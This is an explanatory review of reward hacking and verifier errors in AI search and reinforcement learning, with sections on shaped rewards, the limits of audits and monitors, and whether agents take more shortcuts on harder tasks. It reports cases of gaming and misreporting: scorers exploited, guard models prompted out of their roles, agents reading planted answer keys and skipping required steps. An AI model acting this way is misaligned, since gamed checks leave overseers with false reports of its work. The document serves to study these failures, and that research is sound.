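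Another problem is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of the same width can all touch each other. Small errors in the computer's arithmetic could have made nearly parallel cylinders look like a solution, so the researchers required every contact to lie within a limited region. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of seven cylinders with an error of about 10⁻²³, but with eight the error never fell below 0.003.

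A scorer can also be too narrow even when there is no cheating. For a puzzle about covering a grid with tiles, the researchers asked for a method that works for grids of every size but scored it only on perfect-square sizes, such as 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for all perfect squares, but the program they show was inconsistent on other sizes.

The clearest parallel to the C compiler is a logic puzzle in which the scorer also ranked a correct solution below one that ignored the task. A program had to question guards, some of whom lie, and then choose one of three doors, with a top prize of $110. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should win $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models often misunderstood the complicated questions. Further search found simpler wording, and then prompts that got the models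 to abandon their roles, which reached the full $110.

Other users of these systems report similar problems. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one AlphaEvolve user described a program that redefined what the length of a list means. Before the search began, the researchers had a language model check each scorer for common loopholes. It caught many, but reward hacks were still common. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The probes improved less on test data than expected from their scores during the search.

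*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. The scorer never checked that a program stayed within the budget, and one run found a program that exploited this. In another run, the best program after 1,073 rounds was genuine, but by round 1,264 the search had replaced it with a hack, as the C compiler search did. The hack altered code it was supposed to leave alone. The researchers threw it out and reported the earlier program as their result.

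## A controller rewarded for running tests

The search programs in the previous section follow fixed rules, such as building on the best-scoring version. Researchers can also train a controller to decide when to edit, test and stop. The controller can then exploit its training reward too.

Two students tried this in 2026 as a small project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course. Each of the controller's actions has a plain name, so it is easy to see how the reward went wrong.

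### The Stanford experiment

The controller was a neural network with about 7,000 parameters. It directed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a code model that the students left unchanged, and wrote no code itself. Each episode started with a buggy Python program. At every step the controller chose one of eight actions: a minimal edit, a larger rewrite, a critique, a revision, writing a new test, inspecting the program, running the tests, or stopping. The episode ended when the controller stopped or after 20 steps. The controller's input did not include the code, only 30 numbers that described things like how many tests were failing and which actions it had just taken.

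The problems came from HumanEval+. The controller could run 70% of each problem's tests, and the students used the other 30% as final tests. They compared three rewards:

- The sparse reward pays 1 if the controller stops with a program that passes every visible test, and 0 otherwise.
- The cost-aware reward is the same, minus 0.01 for each test run and 0.1 for every 2,500 tokens the model uses.
- The shaped reward adds bonuses and penalties to the sparse reward to encourage good testing habits.

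| Event | Added to the shaped reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Each failing test repaired | +0.05 |
| New valid test written | +0.05 |
| New test catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Stopping without testing | −0.05 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Writing redundant tests | −0.02 |

The students trained five controllers on each reward and evaluated them on 29 held-out problems.

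| Method | Problems solved | Model calls per problem | Test runs, share of actions | Stops, share of actions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 74% | 4.8 | 8–9% | 15% | 6.4 |
| Cost-aware reward | 78% | 3.4 | 8% | 19% | 5.2 |
| Shaped reward | 0% | 9.0 | 31% | 4% | 14.5 |
| Random actions | 48% | 3.2 | – | – | – |
| One unaided model call | 79% | 1.0 | – | – | – |

All five controllers trained on the shaped reward ended at 0%. The cost-aware controller did about as well as a single call to the code model, but used more than three times as many calls. The one-point difference between them is less than one problem out of 29.

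The shaped reward worked at first for four of the five controllers, but the fifth never solved any problems. By the ninth of 62 training updates, the four were solving 80% to 90% of a ten-problem sample. Three of them had fallen to 0% by the nineteenth update, and the fourth did so about ten updates later.

An earlier version gave a bonus for every test run after an edit. The students limited the bonus to the first run, but all five controllers still collapsed. They didn't remove the other bonuses one at a time, so it isn't clear which ones mattered most.

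### Why the controllers stopped finishing

Suppose five tests are failing at the start. The reward table gives these totals for four ways of spending an episode:

| Plan | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the five tests, run the tests, stop | 3 | 0.02 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.27 |
| Edit and run the tests, ten times | 20 | 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 |
| Edit, write a test that catches a bug, run the tests, six times | 18 | 6 × 0.17 = 1.02 |
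| Repair five tests, then break them again, running the tests after each edit, five times | 20 | 5 × 0.29 = 1.45 |

The last plan earns more reward than solving the problem and stopping, because the table has no penalty for breaking a test that used to pass. The bonus the students patched adds little reward by itself. These plans only illustrate what the reward allows. The students describe the actual episodes as mostly repeated test runs and new tests.

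A controller would earn the most by collecting bonuses for 19 steps and stopping on the twentieth, which also earns the final reward. That takes precise timing, and the controllers seem to have behaved more as if they had a fixed chance of stopping at each step. With a limit of 20 steps, a 19% chance gives an average of 5.2 steps, the same as in the table, and a 4% chance gives 14.0, close to the 14.5 the students measured.

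For a controller like this, going from a 19% chance of stopping to 4% adds about 8.8 steps of bonuses. It also cuts the chance of stopping within the 20 steps from 99% to 56%. If q is the chance that the program passes when the controller stops, and b is the average bonus per step, the change pays off when

8.8b > 0.43q

With q = 0.8, an average bonus of 0.04 per step is enough, and a single new test earns 0.05. On a hard task with q = 0.1, a bonus of 0.005 per step is enough. Bonuses for activity should therefore be more dangerous on hard tasks, where finishing rarely earns a reward, though the students did not test this.

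The 0% result makes the change in behaviour look more extreme than it was. During training, the controllers sampled actions from their learned probabilities, and roughly half of the episodes would still have ended with a stop. The final evaluation was deterministic, so a controller that always took its most likely action could run tests until the limit without ever repairing the program or handing it in. The 0% therefore probably means that the controllers never finished, and it is weak evidence of the quality of the code they could have produced.

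### Bonuses that don't reward going in circles

This is an old problem in reinforcement learning. In a well-known case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for progress towards a goal, and learned to ride in a loop that collected the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

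F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on future rewards. Bonuses of this form never change which policy is best. Any other kind of added bonus might, unless the designer knows more about the task.

Suppose Φ is −0.05 times the number of failing tests and γ is 1. Repairing five tests then earns 0.25 and breaking them again loses 0.25, so the loop in the table earns nothing. The bonus for running tests could work the same way if a freshly tested program had a potential 0.02 higher than an untested one, because the next edit would subtract that 0.02.

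*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that in episodes of limited length, every final state must also have a potential of zero. Otherwise a controller could gain by adding new tests and keeping the credit for them when the episode ends. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which behaviour scores best.

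Another approach is to give the bonuses only if the final result is right. *OpenReward* (2025) did this when training models to judge long answers with the help of tools. Without the condition, the models searched too much, and without tool bonuses they searched too little. In the Stanford experiment, this condition would have removed the reward for an unfinished episode, but the controller could still have increased its reward by waiting until the last step to stop.

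Rewards for larger coding agents have similar loopholes. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether an agent had completed each stage of its work. They noted that the agent could mislead the judge by rerunning the same test command, so they added automatic checks that look for such habits and can only subtract reward. They also limited the stage rewards so that completing more stages can't make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one. Before the penalties, each step scores between 0.5 and 1.5 in a successful attempt and between −1.2 and −0.8 in a failed one.

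### Optimistic and pessimistic verifiers

A bonus for running tests is optimistic because it rewards activity whether or not the program improves. Arunkumar and colleagues measured the effects of optimistic errors in training, using the access-control task from the first section, where a computer can calculate the true quality of every explanation.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against different faulty verifiers and used an exact verifier to track its true score, which started at 0.73. Where they did two runs, the table shows the average.

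| Verifier used in training | Its own score near the end | True score on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Only counts how many true reasons appear | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Only checks the allow-or-block decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.54 | 0.86 |

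The second and third verifiers are optimistic. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one example it named eight features when only three decided the outcome. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every answer the maximum score. Because the scores no longer differed, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

The last three verifiers are pessimistic, meaning they score answers too low on average. The one with a missing rule did no clear harm, because it still ranked the answers almost correctly. The random misreadings did about as much damage as ignoring padding.

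Arunkumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that optimism is worse. They adjusted the damage for how often each verifier misranked answers and how many training steps had any effect. For the same amount of misranking reaching the model, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so only the direction is reasonably well supported. Ignoring padding also did much less damage there (0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22), and the team could not explain why.

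They recommend erring on the side of pessimism. A simpler, practical reason to agree is that pessimistic errors are easier to notice. With random misreadings, the verifier's own score was also poor, which would prompt a developer to investigate. With optimistic verifiers, the scores were near-perfect while the explanations got worse.

Exploiting a verifier may also take some skill. The verifier that ignored padding barely affected a weaker model, Phi-3.5-mini, until the researchers gave the model more initial training.

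### Why verifier results alone are not enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that adding a second controller, which monitors training for signs of hacking and corrects it, cannot be guaranteed to work if that controller receives only the same information as the verifier. The controller's goal is to make false positives less common without making correct answers less common.

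The bill-splitting example shows why. The cent-counting program and the rounding program both pass all the visible checks. Imagine two worlds:

- In the first world, the shares must add up to the total. The cent-counting program is correct and the rounding program is a false positive.
- In the second world, everyone must pay the same amount, even if the total comes out a penny short. The rounding program is correct and the cent-counting program is a false positive.

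The visible checks and their results are the same in both worlds. If training starts from the same model with the same random choices, it produces the same programs, rewards and updates. A controller that receives only this record has to make the same correction in both worlds. That correction can't be right in both, because the rounding program must become less common in the first world and must not become less common in the second.

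Running the same checks more often doesn't help, because the two records stay identical however long they get. Choosing a correction at random doesn't help either. Penalising the model for moving far from its starting point limits how much false positives can increase but can't guarantee that they decrease.

The controller in this proof adjusts training updates, but the argument applies equally to search. A search controller that receives only test results returns the same program in both worlds, and that choice is wrong in one of them.

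In practice, the two worlds are often easy to tell apart. The request in the first section required the shares to add up to the total, which rules out the second world. Moya and colleagues accept this. Their proof only rules out a guarantee that holds for every definition of correctness consistent with the verifier, and a controller may well succeed on a particular task. To do so, it needs some information about correctness that doesn't come from the verifier, such as the specification or an audit of some accepted answers.

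One experiment tested audits on a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but errors in the earlier digits, so the model could pass by copying it. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

The researchers then used audits to find accepted answers that were wrong, and adjusted training to make these less likely without slowing the growth in the acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either correct or a false positive, so with acceptance growing just as fast, fewer false positives meant more correct answers. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. They had designed the task to be easy to exploit, and their audits were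 always right, so these results show that the method can work but not how much auditing a real task would need.

### A leaky test suite that did little damage

Training on imperfect tests doesn't always go this badly. Zhang's study of short Python tasks, described in the first section, compared rewarding programs during training for passing the original tests with rewarding them for passing the larger suite. The training was otherwise the same. Zhang chose the main analysis before running the comparison.

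After 400 steps, the model trained on the larger suite was only 0.20 percentage points better on held-out tasks. The upper confidence limit for the difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Rewards during training were much less accurate. The model trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward, with no matching gain in ability.

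Part of the explanation is that these tests still favour correct programs. The training method draws eight programs for a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and one wrong program in five. Correct programs then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so training still pushes towards correct programs, with 80% of the strength it would have with perfect tests. In general, as Gupta and Joshi explain, the strength is

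J = 1 − f − m

where f is the false-pass rate and m is the chance that the tests reject a correct program. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that wrong answers die out during training when J is above zero and take over when it is below.

In Zhang's main experiment, the false positives neither disappeared nor increased. The formula treats errors as random, but a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. When every passing program in a group is wrong, training reinforces only wrong programs, whatever the average value of J. This happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program.

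The errors were also specific to particular tasks. On tasks that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, 46% of rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2% on the others. Even on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so the model had no single trick to learn. By contrast, copying the hint worked on every problem in Moya and colleagues' experiment, and the Stanford controllers could always run tests. That difference may explain much of why one kind of error grew and the other didn't.

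Short training also partly explains the small difference. Both versions of the model improved by less than 3 points on the held-out tasks of the same kind, so weak tests had little improvement to reduce. A loss of 1.5 points would have been at least half of that improvement.

Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and found no growth in the proportion of groups where every passing program was wrong. This is good evidence against steady growth for one model, but the experiment on the other would have missed a rise of about four points more often than not.

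Results could differ with larger models, longer tasks or other patterns of error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) introduced consistent verifier errors into a simple task. Depending on the pattern of errors, training slowed, stopped improving or collapsed, and neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicted which would happen.

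## Deciding how many attempts each task gets

A controller that retries every task until a program passes uses most of its attempts on hard tasks, where a pass is least trustworthy. The easy and hard tasks in the section on unit tests have solve rates of 80% and 1%, with a false-pass rate of 5%. An easy task needs 1.2 attempts on average to produce a passing program, and a hard one needs 17. With equal numbers of each, 93% of the attempts go to the hard tasks, where only about one passing program in six is correct.

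Coding agents also use more resources on tasks they fail. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed 35 successive releases of one agent and found that unresolved tasks used about 698,000 tokens on average, compared with 259,000 for resolved ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because a task's difficulty often becomes clear only after an agent fails at it.

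### Planning from a labelled pilot

Budget spent on extra attempts could instead go to other options, such as a stronger model or more checking. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Srinivasan Iyengar of Microsoft Research India proposes SPLIT, a method for choosing among these options. It starts with a pilot, typically 8 to 64 answers per sample task, with each answer labeled for whether it is correct and whether the verifier accepted it.

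SPLIT multiplies the chance that the pool contains a correct answer by the chance that the system selects one. For a single model and a pass-or-fail verifier, this gives the formula from the section on unit tests with one addition, the chance t that the verifier accepts a correct candidate:

success = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = tp + (1 − p)f

As before, the first factor is a ceiling on success. It equals the verifier's precision on that task.

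SPLIT averages the formula over the range of solve rates in the pilot, which gives a very different result from using the average rate. Llama-3-8B solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that solve rate, ten draws would include a correct answer for 96% of them. Ten draws actually included one for 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

The planner predicts success for each option on a list and picks the best one within the budget. On tasks outside the pilot, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH because small budgets were too small for even one of its answers.

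In these scores, a wrong answer counts the same as no answer. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, filtering a single attempt through a verifier lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches. SPLIT therefore skips the verifier when there is only one attempt. A team that would rather have no patch than a wrong one might prefer to keep the verifier.

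Iyengar also tried stopping each task once a candidate passed the visible tests and giving the unused attempts to unsolved tasks. This raised success on CodeContests by 0.56 points, but wrong programs rarely pass the public tests there. Iyengar acknowledges that the policy does not account for the risk that a wrong program passes and ends the search on a task.

### Asking the judge again

A system can check each candidate several times instead of drawing more candidates. If the checks make independent errors, a wrong candidate that passes one check 30% of the time passes three in a row only 2.7% of the time. But according to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), this calculation fails when the checks share a blind spot, which new random seeds don't remove.

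SPLIT allows for this by giving each candidate its own chance of acceptance per call, so that some wrong answers fool the judge nearly every time and others hardly ever. Let T_k be the chance that a majority of k calls accepts a correct candidate, and F_k the same chance for a wrong one. Using k calls instead of one lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Voting does harm when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, the solve rate is 40%. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and never accepts the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are deceptive, and the judge accepts each of these 75% of the time. It accepts each of the other wrong answers 5% of the time. With one call, 56% of accepted answers are correct. With a very large number of calls, the majority vote accepts every deceptive answer, and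 the figure falls to 50%.

Iyengar tested the condition on MATH-500 and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Correct answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | about 72% for both | 57% to 64% |
| Share of tasks answered correctly | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

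MATH-500 meets the condition, both overall and on 61% of its individual tasks, but the harm is negligible, so the extra calls mainly wasted money. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

This test sent each call to a randomly chosen judge from those eight, so it doesn't quite test asking one judge repeatedly. Asking the same judge again would leave both rates unchanged if it always repeated its first verdict, as a test suite does.

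Requiring every call to accept is stricter than a majority vote. In the example above, requiring three unanimous calls would raise precision from 56% to 70%. The gain would be larger if the calls were independent, because only 10% of wrong answers would then pass all three, instead of 25%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) finds that, in this case, the ratio of wrong to correct acceptances does not necessarily keep shrinking by a constant factor with each added check.

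Using different models as judges helps less than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their mistakes overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Some of the shared mistakes may be matters of opinion, since people disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, but on a separate preference task the nine votes were also equivalent to only about two independent ones.

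### Which task to attempt next

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, asks how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many tasks. If the controller knows every solve rate, the best order is from the highest solve rate to the lowest, even with a leaky verifier. The argument goes as follows, assuming first that correct candidates always pass:

1. An attempt passes with probability s = p + (1 − p)f. The task then leaves the queue, whether or not the answer is correct.
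2. A failed attempt doesn't change p or f, so a task takes 1/s attempts on average, no matter how many have already failed.
3. The answer that passes is correct with probability p / s.
4. Dividing the expected number of correct answers by the expected number of attempts gives (p / s) ÷ (1 / s) = p.

False passes do not change a task's return per attempt. They remove the task from the queue sooner, but they also make its answer less likely to be correct, and these two effects balance exactly. A standard scheduling result, due to the statistician John Gittins, is that the task with the highest return per attempt should come first. Here that is the task with the highest p.

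| Task | False-pass rate | Average attempts | Passing answer is correct | Correct answers per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 50% | 5% | 1.9 | 95% | 0.5 |
| p = 50% | 20% | 1.7 | 83% | 0.5 |
| p = 10% | 5% | 6.9 | 69% | 0.1 |
| p = 10% | 20% | 3.6 | 36% | 0.1 |

If the verifier also rejects some correct candidates, all returns shrink, but their order stays the same if the rejection rate is equal across tasks.

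Verifier errors can reduce the gain from a good order. Bae compared an informed policy with taking turns among the unsolved tasks, using an average of 16 attempts per MATH problem. The model was Pythia-1.4B, an old, weak model with an average solve rate of 1.3%. With a perfect verifier, the informed policy solved 11.1 percentage points more of the problems. Its advantage fell to 6.7 points at a false-pass rate of 2% and to 0.6 at 5%. At the 5% rate, a problem the model can never solve still has a 56% chance of producing a passing answer in 16 attempts. Both policies then end up accepting answers to nearly all the problems, many of them wrong, so the order hardly matters.

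The controller also needs information about which tasks are solvable. Without it, the controller can't distinguish between tasks with the same number of failures, so it can do no better than try them in turn. Bae's informed policy used another Pythia model's past results on the same problems. Difficulty ratings that strong language models made from the problem text were much less useful, adding at most 1.7 points for the Pythia models.

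Measuring solve rates directly takes a lot of compute. Snell and colleagues chose the search method by difficulty, which they estimated from 2,048 answers per question. Emadi (2026) points out in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that Snell and colleagues didn't count the compute used to generate those answers.

### When to leave a task alone

Bae's argument puts no price on wrong answers. Suppose, as before, that a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good. Ignoring the cost of computation, the rule from the section on unit tests for when to return a passing answer then becomes a rule for when to make an attempt:

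p > c(1 − p)f

This is a special case of a condition that Emadi derives, which also includes rejected correct answers and the cost of each attempt. Neither Emadi nor Bae gives the thresholds and comparisons below, which are simple arithmetic from that condition. Solving for p gives a minimum solve rate of cf / (1 + cf):

| False-pass rate | c = 1 | c = 4 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 17% |
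| 5% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 20% | 17% | 44% | 80% |

With f = 0.05 and c = 4, the controller should not attempt tasks with a solve rate below about 17%, even if it has attempts left. If the tests also reject half of all correct answers, the minimum solve rate rises to 29%.

When f is the same for every task, the controller should still attempt tasks from the highest solve rate to the lowest and stop at the threshold. When f varies, it no longer cancels out. At c = 4, a task with a 30% solve rate and a 20% false-pass rate isn't worth attempting, but one with a 20% solve rate and a 1% false-pass rate is.

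The next table applies this to 100 tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard, as at the start of this section. In the last column, each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores −4.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong but passing | No answer | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 draws per task | 57.8 | 42.1 | 0.1 | −111 |
| One draw per task | 40.5 | 3.0 | 56.5 | +29 |
| Easy tasks only, until one passes | 49.4 | 0.6 | 50.0 | +47 |

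The third policy requires information about which tasks are easy. Without this information, a controller should stop after one draw, because the remaining tasks have an average solve rate of about 14%, just below the threshold.

The pass rate gives an easy estimate of the solve rate. If f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, is 0.05, a task with a 17% solve rate produces passing candidates 21% of the time, so a lower pass rate suggests giving up. This estimate depends on f being right for the particular task. If the model can never solve a task but its tests let through 30% of wrong programs, the estimated solve rate will be about 26%, and the controller will keep drawing candidates for a task it should abandon.

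Refinement needs a different rule, because another round can spoil a correct answer. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* that another repair raises expected accuracy only while the probability that the current answer is correct is below α / (α + β), where α is the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer and β the chance that it spoils a correct one. If a model fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 38% of correct ones, that limit is 34%. In a stress test on GSM8K, their stopping rule made 0.72 repairs on average, and accuracy was 60.6 points higher than when the model always made five.

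### Giving hard tasks more attempts

Many systems instead give hard tasks more attempts. Out of 221 papers on dividing computation unevenly among inputs, Bae counted at least 13 whose methods give the most attempts to the hardest inputs. Most of the others vary something other than the number of attempts, such as the length of the reasoning.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. A controller that starts with the easiest tasks may still make most of its attempts on hard ones, because the easy ones soon pass and leave the queue. If wrong answers are not penalized, it may as well use the rest of its budget on the hard tasks.

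Sometimes there is no verifier to stop on success, and the number of attempts has to be set in advance. If each attempt solves a task with probability p, then after k attempts the next one adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance that the task has been solved. This gain is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), so a 16th attempt helps most on a task with a solve rate of about 6%. Much easier tasks are almost certainly solved by then, and much harder ones probably won't be solved anyway. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found this pattern for DeepSeek-V3 on MATH, where the best plan gave most of the extra attempts to problems of medium difficulty.

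Giving harder tasks more attempts is close to the optimal allocation when the model can solve most tasks within the budget. Bae tested a rule that gives each task enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, the rule achieved 93% of the possible gain for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. It achieved none of the possible gain for Pythia-1.4B on MATH, even when it used the true solve rates, because it gave too many attempts to problems the model couldn't solve.

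In these results, a task counts as solved if any of its attempts is correct. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), one of Bae's 13 papers, uses the same measure while reserving extra computation for harder questions. This measure assumes that something can recognise the correct answer without error. A proof checker comes close because it never accepts an invalid proof, so f and the minimum solve rate are both zero, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. If it rejects a valid proof, for example by running out of time, the system can usually draw another, as Stroebl and colleagues note. The only remaining reason to give up on a hard problem is then the computation required.

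When unit tests or a language model judge the answers, extra attempts on hard tasks make sense only if wrong answers do little harm. Bae's ordering allows for false passes but assumes they are harmless. The minimum solve rate doesn't rely on that assumption, but it requires estimates of p, f and c. Underestimating f is especially risky because it lowers the threshold and admits hard tasks whose passing answers are mostly wrong.

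## Whether agents take more shortcuts on harder tasks

In the previous section, the wrong answers that passed the checks were mostly honest mistakes. An agent that can read files and run commands may also try to game the check, for example by looking for the answer key. In most experiments, agents do this more often when the honest work gets harder. They do it less often when the shortcut gets harder. A harder task can change the difficulty of both.

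### What a shortcut saves

Suppose honest work succeeds with probability p and costs w in effort, while a shortcut succeeds with probability q and costs v. If passing earns a reward of 1, the shortcut pays better when

q − v > p − w

A harder task lowers p or raises w, which makes an unchanged shortcut more attractive by comparison. Agents don't literally calculate this, and many don't take shortcuts that would benefit them. A model trained not to cheat behaves as if v were larger.

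A shortcut can save much more work as a task gets harder. One of the shortcuts that Roth and colleagues planted in their games is a bug in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves under the real rules but only 2n − 1 with the bug, so the bug saves 2 of 7 moves with three disks and 114 of 127 with seven.

The team tested five models on three games, each at five levels of difficulty. Tower of Hanoi had 3 to 7 disks, the 15-puzzle started from 5 to 50 random moves, and Wordle allowed 6 guesses at the easiest level and 2 at the hardest. Every version contained a bug and a hidden solution file. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose steadily with difficulty.

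Each model played each version only 10 times, and 3 hacks in 10 games is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. But the direction of the effect is consistent across 750 games. Harder puzzles can also last longer, which gives an agent more time to open the solution file out of curiosity, but that wouldn't explain a rise in Wordle, where harder games are shorter. In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that it was unlikely to deduce the word with its one remaining guess and began looking for a leaked answer.

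Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost had much less effect. It made little difference overall, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked slightly less when told this.

### Longer tasks with the same shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs closer to normal work than games are, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each step had a standard and a hard variant. The hard variants had 2 to 10 times as much data, misleading extra files and tighter limits on time and memory, but models could still take the same shortcuts, such as skipping required steps and reading files meant for the grader.

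The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Standard variants | Hard variants | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.5 times |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 4.6 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 2.1 times |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 1.7 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 1.6 times |

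The pattern across models is very unlikely to be chance. The rises from zero are much weaker evidence. Thaman says they are not significant on their own, and 1.8% is about five exploits if the hard variants were scored about as often as the standard ones.

Part of the rise may come from hard tasks taking longer. Honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. If an agent had the same small chance of an exploit at every call, its exploit rate would nearly double. This roughly matches the seven models with the highest standard rates, whose rates were 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on the hard variants. Rates rose much more for the four models with low but nonzero standard rates, but each of those starting rates rests on only about two exploits. The results therefore show more exploits on harder tasks, but don't clearly show that an agent is more inclined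 to cheat at each call.

Difficulty may also lead agents to take more shortcuts because it leaves them unsure whether their work is right. When Thaman linked steps into longer chains, exploit rates jumped at the fifth step, the first one graded on data the agent can't see and so can't use to check its answer.

### Answer keys in the working folder

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted the reference solution and tests for each of 89 command-line tasks in a folder in the agent's workspace, and used software to record every access to them. They tested five agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

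Agents opened the planted files more often on harder tasks in runs where the prompt warned that the environment might contain a vulnerability and told them to avoid it. The researchers sorted tasks by how long models took to solve them honestly: 40 took up to 5 minutes, 27 took 5 to 15 minutes, and 22 took longer or were never solved.

This average depends heavily on one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in 60% of these runs, compared with 12% to 25% for the other four, and accounted for nearly half of all hacks. The difficulty measure also mixes long tasks with tasks the models can't do.

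It is also debatable how much of this is cheating. The note in the planted folder says what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without the warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had used the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

Half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, when an agent is usually still looking through the files, which suggests that agents don't cheat only as a last resort. By contrast, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that attempts to recover the answer typically began after honest work had stalled and were concentrated on harder tasks, although the sample was only 20 tasks with three runs each.

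The evidence from machine-learning tasks is mixed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in such tasks and found that hacking fell as the datasets grew, possibly because a larger dataset makes an honest pattern easier to find. But the task with no honest pattern had one of the lower hacking rates, at 16%. The rate was low partly because the judges counted reading the hidden labels, which agents often did on this task, as hacking only if the submitted solution used them.

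Results also vary widely with the kind of shortcut. Four of the five agents in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* hacked at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie, and at least 78% of the time on a benchmark where agents can pass the tests only by cheating.

### When only the shortcut earns a reward

Training can make a shortcut common even if the model rarely tries it at first. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics chips. A 7-billion-parameter model often returned the reference program it was supposed to replace. They suggest that the model was too weak to write correct programs, so the hacked ones were probably the only ones that earned any reward.

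Their training method makes this worse. Like Zhang's, it favours answers that beat their group's average, and it reinforces each answer in proportion to

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the whole group. Suppose a group has 16 answers, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If one hack passes and everything else fails, the hack gets A = 3.9. If eight honest answers pass as well, the same hack gets only 0.9, and the honest answers get 0.9 each. The hack gets over four times as much reinforcement on the hard task, and no honest answer competes with it.

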